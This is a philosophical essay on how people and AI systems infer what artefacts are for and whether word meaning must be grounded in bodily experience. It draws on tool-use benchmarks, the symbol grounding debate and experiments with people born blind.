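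Whether a model has to infer the maker's movement also depends on the form of its input. Some drawing programs store a sketch as a sequence of pen positions and times instead of a grid of pixels, so a model that receives this sequence already has a record of the movement. It still could not tell from one curve whether the person was drawing a smile or a hull. The fourth premise is therefore as false for a machine as it is for a person, even when the machine has a perfect record of the gesture.

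Testing whether a model understands the message requires keeping the drawing the same and changing the situation. An experimenter could present the sketch of a dog as a sign on a garden gate, then on the door of a food shop, and ask what the maker wanted people to do. A model that only names the object would answer "dog" both times. A better test would also ask what the maker would have drawn if dogs were welcome in the shop but bicycles were not. To answer, the model, like a human viewer, has to connect the drawing with a purpose that the strokes don't reveal.

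## Working out what an artefact is for

An observer puzzled by a tool can pick it up and try it, but she can do little more with a puzzling drawing than look at it again, so tools should suit embodied theories better than drawings do. How much she learns by trying the tool depends on whether she wants to know what she can do with it or what its maker meant it for.

### What a chair allows and what it is for

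The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an object makes possible for an agent with a given body and skills. A chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. It can also be stood on to change a light bulb, wedged against a door to keep it shut, or burned for heat. Its function is narrower. Somebody made it for sitting, and that remains its function even after a leg breaks and nobody can sit on it.

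Having a body like the maker's helps a great deal in perceiving an artefact's affordances. An adult can see that a chair's seat is at the right height for her knees, and if she is unsure she can sit down. But she could stand on it just as successfully, so she can't tell from success alone which action the maker intended. Her body gives her a clue, because a seat at knee height with a support where a human back would be is hard to explain unless somebody expected people to sit there. To use this clue, however, she has to ask why the object has those proportions, which is a question about its history.

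Philosophers disagree about how much of that history matters. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) contrasts two kinds of account. In one, a thing's function is the part it plays in a larger system, such as a spam filter's part in an email program. In the other, its function comes from a history of selection and use. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats laws as a kind of artefact, distinguishes design function from use function and argues that the second can replace the first. Pipe cleaners, for example, were designed to clean pipes, but many people now know them only as a craft material. The philosopher Don Ihde, whom *Mimetic Poet* (2024) discusses, coined the phrase "designer fallacy" for the idea that a designer can build a technology's purposes and uses into it.

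These are good reasons to deny that the maker's intention settles what a thing is for today. There is still a fact about what the maker intended, however, and the first pipe cleaners were intended for cleaning pipes.

### Contingencies that last longer than a glance

In the original theory, sensorimotor contingencies mostly concern what happens to the senses as soon as the agent moves. Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel extended the idea to longer stretches of time. In their scheme, the shortest contingencies distinguish seeing from touching. Longer ones belong to objects; knowing a sponge, for example, means knowing what happens when one squeezes it, wets it and squeezes it again. The longest cover whole courses of action and the agent's goals. CORDIS, the European Union's research project database, describes a project built on the same idea, in which extended contingencies can define object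 concepts and action plans, and mastering them can lead to goal-oriented behaviour.

Maye and Engel's *Extending sensorimotor contingency theory* (2013) applies a computational model of contingencies to prediction, planning and the choice of actions. In outline, the robot keeps a record of its recent actions and sensations. It counts how often each outcome has followed each action after a given stretch of history, and turns the counts into probabilities. If some outcomes are better for it than others, it can work out the expected value of an action:

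expected value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × V(*o*)

Here *h* is the recent history, *a* the action, *o* a possible outcome and V(*o*) its value, and the sum is over all possible outcomes. Suppose that, with an obstacle close ahead, the robot has collided eight times out of ten when it drove forward and once in ten when it turned. If a collision counts as −1 and anything else as 0, driving forward is worth −0.8 and turning −0.1, so the robot turns. It can also compare sequences of actions before carrying any of them out, by adding each predicted outcome to the history and predicting the next one from there.

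Maye, Engel, Matej Hoffmann and their colleagues tested a model of this kind in 2012 on Puppy, a four-legged robot that ran over different surfaces. Puppy's sensor readings distinguished the surfaces better when the model also included the robot's actions, and better still when it included a longer sequence of them. The robot then used this knowledge to choose more stable gaits. This is decent evidence that contingencies over longer periods carry information that a single reading lacks. It is still far from showing how a robot could work out what a tool is for, because a surface can suit a certain gait without having been made for any purpose.

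But if a robot with arms learned in this way that swinging a hammer by its handle drives a nail into wood, it would have a useful concept of things that drive nails. The concept would rightly include a heavy stone of a suitable shape, since the robot could use one if there were no hammer. Yet only the hammer has a maker who intended it for driving nails. The goals in extended contingencies are also the agent's own, so even a robot with an excellent plan for using a hammer has learned nothing directly about the hammer's maker.

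Acting may nevertheless be the only way for some agents to check their ideas about what a thing does. Windridge and Thill argue in *Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition* that an agent that invents new categories needs a way to find out when one is wrong, and that it can do this by predicting what it will perceive if it acts. Marzena Bielecka and Andrzej Bielecki similarly argue in *Philosophical Problems in Science* (2025) that to understand a functional property, an agent must verify it by comparing the state it predicted with the state it achieved. Both arguments are about whether a thing can serve a purpose, which does not settle what the thing is for. An agent that believed wrenches were for driving nails would pass the test if it drove a nail with one, even though its belief is false.

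### Purposes that form during the making

In the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris's material engagement theory, thinking takes place partly in the handling of materials. A potter at the wheel feels the clay begin to sag and changes her grip, and the form of the pot results from many such exchanges. Someone striking flakes from a stone has to respond to how each flake breaks, so on Malafouris's view the stone helps to shape the intention. The intention to make this particular pot or handaxe need not exist before the making starts. He thinks talk of the maker's intention usually assumes a mistaken picture of making, in which a craftsman first has a complete plan and then imposes it on the material.

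This seems right about a good deal of craft, and it gives an observer a reason to look for signs that the maker changed plans, such as a flaw they worked around. It is less convincing as an argument that the maker had no prior intention at all. A potter who discovers the curve of the rim at the wheel usually sat down to make a bowl. Even if the purpose emerged halfway through, the finished bowl has one, and someone who finds it later still has to work out what it was.

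### Reasoning back to a maker

On a rival account, people understand artefacts by reasoning about their design, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "design stance". Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven predicts that it will ring then because alarm clocks are designed to do so, and she needn't know whether a spring or a battery drives it. She can also reason in reverse, working out what an unfamiliar device is for from what it would be good at. Dennett does not think the designer's private intentions settle an artefact's function, so his stance is a method for finding functions rather than a theory of what determines them.

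In a 1996 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom gave the maker a larger role. On his account, people judge something to be a chair if the best explanation of its appearance and possible uses is that someone intended to make a chair and succeeded. This explains why a broken chair is still a chair and why a tree stump at a convenient height is not. Shape and usability are evidence of that intention, so a new kind of chair can look unlike any earlier one.

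Experiments on functional fixedness test how strongly an object's known function influences people's thinking. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) defines functional fixedness as a tendency to focus on a tool's familiar uses because of prior knowledge and expectations. In Karl Duncker's classic problem, people must fix a candle to a wall using tacks and a box. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, which people find harder to see if the box has been holding the tacks.

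Tim German and Margaret Defeyter gave children a similar problem in 2000, in which they had to use a box as a platform so that a toy could reach a high shelf. Six- and seven-year-olds were slower to think of this when they had first seen the box used as a container, but five-year-olds were not. German and Clark Barrett reported in 2005 that the effect also occurs among the Shuar of Ecuador's Amazon region, whose households had few specialised manufactured tools. So the effect does not depend on growing up with many such tools.

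German and Defeyter explain this by proposing that older children have come to treat what a thing was designed for as central to what it is. A simpler explanation is that people get stuck on whatever use they have just seen or know best, without thinking about a maker at all. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell children that somebody made an unfamiliar object for one purpose, let them watch people use it for another, and then test which of these makes it harder for them to think of a third.

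A game provides more direct evidence that people reason about designers. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to act as designers and place identical-looking keys on trays in a simple maze. The designers knew which door each key opened and wanted to help a player who didn't. Fifty other people then saw the most common placements, learned that another person had designed the room to help, and rated how likely each key was to open each door.

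Ying and colleagues compared the players with two models. In the "literal" model, a player assumes that a key probably opens whichever door is a short walk away. In the "pragmatic" model, a player assumes that the designer balances a short walk against the chance of being misunderstood, and infers which door would best explain the designer's choice. In one room, a key lay midway between two doors and people favoured door 2, presumably because a helpful designer would have put a key for door 1 in the tray on the left. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if designers would put a door 1 key in the middle tray 10% of the time and a door 2 key there 60% of the time, and both doors were equally likely beforehand, the player should be about 86% confident in door 2.

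The designers' choices correlated at 0.954 with the predictions of a model that considers the player's reasoning, and at only 0.316 with those of one that just minimises walking. For the players, the difference was much smaller, 0.949 against 0.906, and the confidence intervals overlap. Distance alone can therefore explain most of what the players did, and considering the designer matters mainly where distance doesn't settle the choice. The players also knew the goal and that there was a helpful designer, whereas somebody who digs a tool out of the ground knows neither.

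### A rib from an excavation

An archaeologist might find a flat piece of deer rib, as long as a hand, with one end rounded and highly polished. Nobody on the site has seen one before. The same evidence plays a different role in the sensorimotor account than in the inference to a maker.

| Evidence | Learning by handling and trying | Reasoning about the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | The rib sits well in the palm and lets the hand press and rub | A hollow cut for the thumb would suggest that somebody planned for a hand there |
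| Wear | The polish and fine scratches fit rubbing back and forth on something soft | Cutting marks underneath the polish would show that the end had its shape before anyone used it |
| Context | Hide and clay found nearby are materials worth trying it on | Hide scrapers in the same room, and no pottery, make one purpose more likely |
| Convention | Little use, unless the archaeologist has handled similar tools | Thirty ribs from other sites, all rounded in the same way, would suggest a shape that people aimed for |

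The archaeologist can carve a copy, rub it on hide for a few hours and compare its polish with the original's. Her hands are much like those of whoever held the original, and with practice she may well learn that the tool works best at a low angle. If the polish matches, she has good evidence of how people used the rib. She doesn't yet know whether anyone made it for that use, because years of rubbing could have given the same rounded end to a broken rib picked up from the floor.

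The order of the marks helps here, as the table suggests. If cutting marks run under the polish, somebody rounded the end before the polish formed. Specialists learn a lot from such traces, and *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) lists tool marks, joins and surface treatment among the visual evidence of how people made an old object. But a potter might have rounded the end to smooth clay, and a hide-worker might have borrowed the tool later. Only context and convention can help answer that question, and an archaeologist without hands could weigh them equally well.

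Suppose that the first such ribs became round only through wear, and that people later began carving new ones to match. Malafouris's view fits this history well, because the purpose grew out of use before it guided any carving. In this history, only the later ribs have a design intention behind their shape, even though the earliest have the same shape and the same affordances.

### What machines can say about tools

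Vision-language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what tools are for, but they have never held one. If bodies reveal affordances more readily than functions, these models should identify functions more readily than affordances, and on familiar tools they do. In *PhysToolBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models more than 1,000 pictures of numbered objects, each paired with a task, and asked which objects to use. GPT-5 got 90% right when the picture included a standard tool for the job. When it had to improvise, for instance by tightening a screw with a coin, it got 46%, while the five human participants scored between 82% and 89%.

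The most informative questions are about broken tools, such as a cracked plunger, which is meant for unblocking drains but can no longer be used for that. GPT-5 answered only 37% of these correctly, while every human scored at least 90%. It seems to have often answered based on the tool's function and overlooked its condition. Knowledge of standard functions was also a poor predictor of skill at improvising. GLM-4.5V matched GPT-5 on standard tools but scored 11 points lower on improvised ones. These models are now old, and current ones may score differently.

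In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in ten language models. The models could often name a plausible substitute for a missing tool, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part of it and the property that made it work. A key can open a taped box because its tip is hard and narrow, but a model that answers "the key" may not have worked that out. Qian and colleagues used a language model to help write the reference list of uses, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

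A model can use a part's name to work out what the part is for, for example by guessing that a "button" is pushed. In *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 whether parts of household objects are for pushing, pulling or lifting. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.53, and no model beat that when the prompt gave the target part's coordinates but not its name. With the part named, scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.74, and removing the picture did not lower GPT-5's score. The main set had only 19 objects, but the results are a useful warning about tests in which the label gives away the function.

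Robots have to find affordances without that help. *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined GPT-6 Astra with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The robot had to move a keyring from one peg to another, cut through sand and put the piece in a bowl, and lift a plate from a rack to a higher shelf, using tools for which it had no demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra built a simulation of each tool, proposed a part to use, tried it and revised the proposal. In one trial on the keyring task, the chosen part did not enter the ring. In the next, the ring slid off because the hook tilted forwards. The third attempt held the ring.

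In simulation, the affordances that GPT-6 Astra predicted directly led to success 37.8% of the time, against 86.1% for the full system. That looks like strong support for learning by trying. But the system already reached about 62% before it revised anything, so roughly half of the improvement must have another source, probably the demonstrations with other tools that it had compared beforehand. Success was lower on the real robot:

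| Method | Familiar tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Movement model alone | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| With affordances, no simulated trials | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| With affordances refined in simulated trials | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| With affordances supplied by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Even when people supplied the affordances, the robot failed more than half the time with unseen tools, so much of the difficulty lay in moving correctly. The trials that improved its choice of affordances used a simulated arm. This suggests that an agent can discover how to use a new tool before any physical body has touched it, though an embodied theorist can say that the agent is still learning from the consequences of movement.

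The system did not have to work out what the tools were for. Zhou and colleagues supplied the task, and the system looked for a part that would do it. If a garden fork and a coat hanger can both lift the ring, they are equivalent for that task. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer example, a box with switches, sliders, wires, buttons and a dial, built to test whether robots can handle familiar features on a new object. A robot could operate them all perfectly without knowing that the box was a test.

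Tests of intended function mostly use other kinds of material. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) gave language models descriptions of how a product's components work together and asked what the product was for. The models did moderately well at this and worst at recognising absurd designs. These results make it harder to credit them with the design stance, since reasoning from good design ought to make bad designs easy to recognise.

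With historical objects, most of the evidence comes from convention. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Provenance Analysis of Archaeological Artifacts via Multimodal RAG Systems*, built a system that finds catalogued objects resembling a new one and has a model propose its date, place and culture. Experts who tried it on Bronze Age pieces from the British Museum found it gave them useful starting points. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, asked nine models to attribute cultural objects from images. The models got all five catalogue fields right for only 2% to 8% of objects, and they tended to attribute an object by the style it resembled instead of the record of who made it. Resemblance is reasonable evidence, and the archaeologist with thirty similar ribs relies on it too. It fails with copies and with objects unlike any known ones, where an observer has to reason about why somebody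 would have made this one.

None of these studies tested one system on both what the same unfamiliar tools can do and what they were made for, so they can't show directly whether skill with affordances carries over to intended function. An experimenter could commission new tools that each have a second good use, and have the makers record the use they intended. A robot would first try the tools, then say which use the maker had intended. There is little reason to expect the practice to help it much with identifying the intended use, since both uses would have worked.

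## Whether meaning must be grounded in bodily experience

Language models can often say what a plunger is for, having learned about plungers mostly from text. A critic may object that they learned only which words go with "plunger", and that none of those words means anything to them. If so, a model is rearranging other people's words, however good its answers are. Many embodied theorists add that words get their meaning from bodily experience in people too. The claim about people is easier to test, because psychologists can study what happens when people read and what people know about things they have never been able to perceive.

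### A dictionary, a room and a robot

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that her task seems hopeless because she can look up one string of shapes and find another, but never gets from the shapes to the things they stand for.

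Harnad thought that machines could solve the symbol grounding problem by connecting some of their symbols to a network that learns to sort sensory input. Only a basic vocabulary would need grounding this way. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one at first sight. So even Harnad, who takes the problem seriously, doesn't require experience of everything a person can talk about.

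Harnad was building on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a detailed rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes and send back sensible answers. They think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't. He concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. Searle's question was about understanding, while Harnad asked only whether the symbols have a meaning of their own.

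According to the robot reply, the room does not understand Chinese because it has no contact with the world. If the room were inside a robot with cameras and limbs, the robot could connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answers that the cameras' signals would reach him as more symbols he does not understand, and that some of the symbols he sends out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, considers it generally agreed that adding sensors does not solve the basic problem.

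Sensorimotor theorists have a better response than that suggests. O'Regan and Noë's engineers, whose control cables were scrambled, were in a similar position to Searle in the robot's head, but they could pull levers and see what changed. Searle can't do this because he has to follow the rulebook at every step. If he could experiment, he might notice that one shape always arrives when the robot's hand closes on something. But he and the engineers already understand what hands and cameras are, so the example shows how someone with concepts could connect new signals to them. It doesn't explain how a system gets its first concept.

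### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller turned this old worry into an argument about language models. A system trained only on the form of language, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue, has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about an utterance, such as marks on a page or sounds. They treat meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intentions, and to understand an expression is to recover the intention that goes with it. For the scratched arrow, the pair might be the arrow and its maker's intention to tell walkers that the hut is to the left. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which an expression has whoever uses it. A listener combines this with what she knows about the speaker to work out the intention. The argument can be set out in four premises:

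1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intentions.
2. Those intentions are about things outside language.
3. Training on text supplies only the expressions.
4. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.

It follows that training on text alone cannot yield meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets good at predicting what each person will say next. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, until the other person writes that a bear is attacking and she has some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

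The bear example has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. Gubelmann cites Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson's objection that most people would also be useless in a bear attack, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand English. He also adds two more islanders, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk of nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them could give excellent advice without ever having touched a stick. Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus would be repeating advice it doesn't understand, but then the bear attack no longer tests understanding, and their argument depends entirely on its premises.

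Some philosophers reject the first premise. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to other concepts. Someone who knows what "inheritance" means knows that a person has died, that their property passes to someone else, and that relatives may quarrel about it. Texts show these connections well. Their argument is more convincing for "inheritance" than for "red", so the premise may hold for some words but not others.

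The second premise has exceptions. A sentence about the spelling of "rhythm" or a proof about prime numbers contains much of what the writer is discussing. A transcript of a chess game records every position, whether or not the players used a physical board.

The third premise no longer describes how developers build most models. After training a model on text, they usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. A low rating for an answer that missed the point of a question is evidence about what the questioner meant. Many models also learn from captioned pictures. Bender and Koller's argument covers only models trained on form alone, so it doesn't apply to models trained in either of these ways, but that doesn't mean they understand.

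The fourth premise is true if learning a relation means being certain of it, but people often infer one side of a relation from the other. When Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, the script of Bronze Age Crete, he relied heavily on patterns in the signs themselves. He also used knowledge from outside the tablets to guess that some groups of signs were the names of Cretan towns. The patterns greatly narrowed the possibilities, but he still needed a few connections to the world.

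Text alone cannot convey the full meaning of "left" and "right". A reader can learn from it that the heart lies slightly to the left, that most people write with the right hand, and that someone facing north has west on the left. But these statements would be just as consistent if "left" meant what we call right and everything they describe were mirrored, so a learner that had only the statements could not tell which side is which. It would need something it shared with the writers, though this could be as little as one photograph of an arrow captioned "pointing left".

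*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that when an expression has several meanings, as "bank" does, the speaker's intentions must determine which is correct. It concludes that LLM outputs have no meaning because LLMs lack such intentions. Even if this is right, an LLM without communicative intentions might recognise other people's, just as a walker at a fork can understand an arrow without having anything to tell anyone.

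### Three ways to connect a word to the world

In much of this debate, "grounding" refers to several different things. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) distinguish three kinds of grounding in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. The table applies them to the word "snow".

| Kind of grounding | What connects a speaker with snow | What an LLM trained on text has |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Seeing snow, feeling its cold, shovelling it | Nothing of its own |
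| Causal-informational | A reliable chain of causes that carries information from snow to the speaker | A chain that runs through human writers |
| Social-normative | Making claims about snow that others can challenge, and giving reasons for them | Patterns left in text by people who do this |

Floridi and colleagues argue that LLMs circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. On their view, human writers connected their words with the world through perception, action and argument. LLMs have none of these in their own right, but they exploit the connections that humans made.

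To make this precise, they compare two routes from a question to an answer. Let *h* be a person's situation when she asks something. P_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that it contains nothing the person could not have found. If somebody asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, although it leaves out water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. By this definition a true statement also counts as a hallucination if the available texts don't support it.

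The definition helps in judging reliability, but it doesn't settle anything about meaning, because a system with eyes and hands could pass or fail it in the same way. Floridi and colleagues base their conclusion about meaning on another part of the framework, a diagram in which an arrow for experience leads from people to the world and the model's route has no such arrow. The diagram shows their view clearly, but anyone who thinks a model can have its own connection with the world would draw it differently.

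Floridi and colleagues also extend the conclusion to systems with cameras and to robots. They argue that a photograph is a representation made by people, so a model that learns from photographs is still learning from human content. That is fair for a photograph somebody chose to take and caption, but much less convincing for the camera on a moving robot, since nobody decides what it records from moment to moment. They reply that the robot only processes representations of its sensor data, whereas people experience the world. But a human brain also receives only nerve impulses. If the difference is that people are conscious of what they see, the argument is now about consciousness, and a better connection between words and things would not make a system conscious.

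### Whether a borrowed connection is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that causal-informational grounding is enough for a model's internal states to refer to things. They call this relation "referential grounding" and set two conditions for it. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful.

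Suppose part of a model's internal activity varies with which city a text is about. If training strengthened that activity because it helped the model answer questions about Paris correctly, then the activity represents Paris on this account. The second condition also explains how the model can be wrong, which a correlation alone can't explain. If a state whose function is to indicate Paris occurs when the text is about Lyon, that is a mistake, as the arrow was when it pointed away from the hut.

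The most obvious objection is that the model got its connection second-hand. Floridi and colleagues call its reference parasitic on that of human writers. But people also depend on others for most of what they talk about. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, and few people have studied quarks directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this reply, but accept that LLMs, unlike people, depend on others for everything. This difference matters if Harnad is right that descriptions work only for someone who already has a basic vocabulary, but not if reference can pass along a chain of speakers to someone who lacks that vocabulary.

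Another objection is that people who rate answers may approve of a confident falsehood, in which case training favours states that track what raters believe about Paris. This worry mostly disappears where developers can check answers automatically, as in arithmetic. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more cautiously, that predicting text may be enough in some limited domains. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts.

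On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. A language model that turns requests into robot commands gains no new references just because the robot moves. It may gain some if training selects its internal states because they help movements succeed, as can happen in newer systems that learn from images, joint positions and actions together.

Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that none of this shows that LLMs understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks how much the result matters if it doesn't show this. It seems to matter somewhat, because it removes one common reason for denying that a model understands anything. But a state that refers to the hut may not help a model work out why somebody scratched an arrow pointing towards it.

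Gubelmann thinks LLMs have no grounding problem to solve. He traces the problem to the theory that people think in an inner language. Nobody uses the symbols of that language in conversation, so they need some other source of meaning. He thinks words get their meaning from the norms that govern their use in a community, and that an LLM can learn those norms from the patterns they leave in text. The LLM's internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, would need grounding only if they worked like the symbols of an inner language. In 2024 he saw no good evidence that they do, though he accepts that later findings could change this.

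This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every word needs its own link to an object. But some norms for using a word concern more than its relation to other words. English speakers say that ripe tomatoes are red, but they also call a red tomato "red" when they see it and hand over the red one when asked. A model that receives only text can describe these last two practices but can't take part in them. Floridi and colleagues add that members of a community answer for what they say, whereas the people who build and use a model answer for what it produces. Gubelmann could reply that a blind speaker can't pick out the red tomato by sight either, yet her word "red" has meaning.

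Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since LLMs predict text very well without it, but that the other three need an environment with consistent rules and feedback. This environment can be entirely digital. They imagine a language model that tries to earn money on the internet by selling code and small programs, and learns which methods pay best.

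A software agent without a body could plausibly learn the meaning of some words through its own actions. It could connect "download" and "delete" with what it does and what happens as a result, much as a child connects "push" with pushing, but it would have no comparable connection for "heavy". Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. Their argument therefore leaves open what the agent could understand about a hammer.

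The disagreement is also partly about words. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space. A sensorimotor theorist could say that an agent whose actions change its inputs in lawful ways already has a simple sort of body, even if the agent is software. The two sides would then disagree only about whether to call the agent embodied.

### Reading the word "kick"

The main evidence that bodily experience is part of human word meaning comes from the brain's response to verbs. In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned 14 people while they silently read 50 words each for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The participants were not asked to move or think about moving while they read. The researchers also scanned them while they moved their tongues, fingers and feet. Each kind of word produced activity along the brain's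 motor strip, in areas that overlapped with or lay next to those for moving the relevant body part.

The correspondence between verbs and body parts is unlikely to be chance. However, the scanner measured changes in blood flow, which take several seconds, while people understand a familiar word in well under a second. The motor activity might therefore be a by-product of understanding the word, as when somebody reads "lemon" and then imagines the taste.

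Pulvermüller, Hauk and two colleagues tried to rule this out in 2005 by applying weak magnetic pulses shortly after a word appeared. Stimulating the leg area on the left side of the brain made people respond faster to leg words than to arm words, and stimulating the arm area did the reverse. This is better evidence than the scans, because changing the motor activity changed the responses. But people only had to decide whether each string of letters was a real word, which is very different from explaining what it means, and the helping claim also predicts faster responses.

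Another line of evidence has largely collapsed. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved the hand away to accept "Close the drawer". The result became known as the action–sentence compatibility effect, and textbooks and articles often cited it as proof that people simulate what they read.

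In a study published in 2022, Richard Morey and a large group of colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak themselves, tested one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. They published their plan before collecting the data. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. The result removes what seemed to be the clearest behavioural evidence that understanding a sentence involves preparing to act. Other versions of the experiment could still show an effect, and the result doesn't count against the brain scans.

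In 2008, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed a different interpretation of the brain evidence, in which concepts have an abstract core that doesn't belong to any sense or movement. When someone reads "kick", activity spreads from this core to the motor system, which may then make the concept richer or easier to apply in a particular situation. The motor activity could therefore be a result of understanding the word rather than the means of understanding it, just as Pavlov's dogs salivated as a result of recognising a signal for food.

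Evidence from patients supports this reading. Some people with apraxia, a loss of skilled movement after brain damage, can no longer use a hammer correctly but can still name it and say what it is for. If the movements were part of the concept, losing them should damage it. An embodied theorist can reasonably answer that these patients have lost part of the concept, namely how a hammer is used. But the theorist then concedes that people can still know a hammer's purpose without that part, and purpose is what matters for design intention.

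Mahon and Caramazza's theory is also weak because it fits almost any motor response, since it doesn't specify when activity spreads from the abstract core, and because nobody has a very good account of what that core consists of. The evidence so far counts against a strong constitutive claim about action words, but it doesn't establish Mahon and Caramazza's alternative.

### What people born blind know about colour

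Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks his students what "red" means. They suggest that it's a colour, or give a wavelength, but none of these answers is what a child learns. He concludes that we learn the meaning by experiencing red things. John Locke used a similar example in the 17th century, the story of a blind man who decided, after much study, that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

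In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what people blind from birth know about how animals look. Twenty blind participants and two groups of sighted people ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out. The groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

The exception is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned about appearance by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Their errors suggest that they infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. By this reasoning, a bat should have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. So they had done more than store sentences, and their inferences about things they had never seen were often right.

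In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues found a similar division within knowledge of colour. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups agreed about why things have the colours they do. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. Both also understood that the colour of a stop sign has a purpose and that the colour of a car usually doesn't.

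Brain scans fit this result. Xiaoying Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that an area in the front of the temporal lobe reflected which fruits and vegetables have similar colours, in people born blind as well as in sighted people. Visual areas carried the same information only in the sighted. Sighted people seem to have two stores of colour knowledge, one of which depends on having seen colours.

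A body can still influence what a word comes to mean. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a young blind child called Kelli. When they told her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. Kelli had taken "look" to mean exploring by touch. This example supports embodied theories, because her body shaped what she learned. But blind adults know quite well what sighted people mean by "look", so that first meaning did not limit what she could later learn.

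### Which claim holds for which meanings

The evidence favours different claims for different kinds of meaning.

| Kind of meaning | Role of bodily experience |
|---|---|
| What red looks like | Probably necessary to acquire it. Someone who goes blind at 40 can remember red, but no description seems to give it to a person born blind |
| Picking out red things by sight | Constitutive, since seeing is part of the ability |
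| What "kick" means | At most a help, on present evidence |
| What a hammer or a stop sign is for | No particular sense or movement seems necessary, though experience helps with details |
| What someone meant to convey | Not tested by these experiments |

The second row is the constitutive claim's clearest success, but it was already obvious that a person can't recognise colours by sight without sight. Defenders of strong embodiment usually want the claim to hold for understanding "kick" and knowing what a hammer is for as well, and the experiments don't support that.

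The acquisition claim is harder to judge, because evidence from people can't show whether some bodily experience is necessary. People born blind can learn a great deal about colour, but they have touch, hearing and a moving body, and they learned to speak among people who could point things out to them. Their other senses may have given them all the perceptual grounding that Harnad's basic vocabulary needs. Differences between people's judgements and those of LLMs trained only on text might show which parts of meaning the models lack. Any remaining difference would still need interpreting, since people born blind also disagree with the sighted about bananas, and no one concludes that they don't know what a banana is.

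## What models recover of bodily meaning, with and without vision or a robot body

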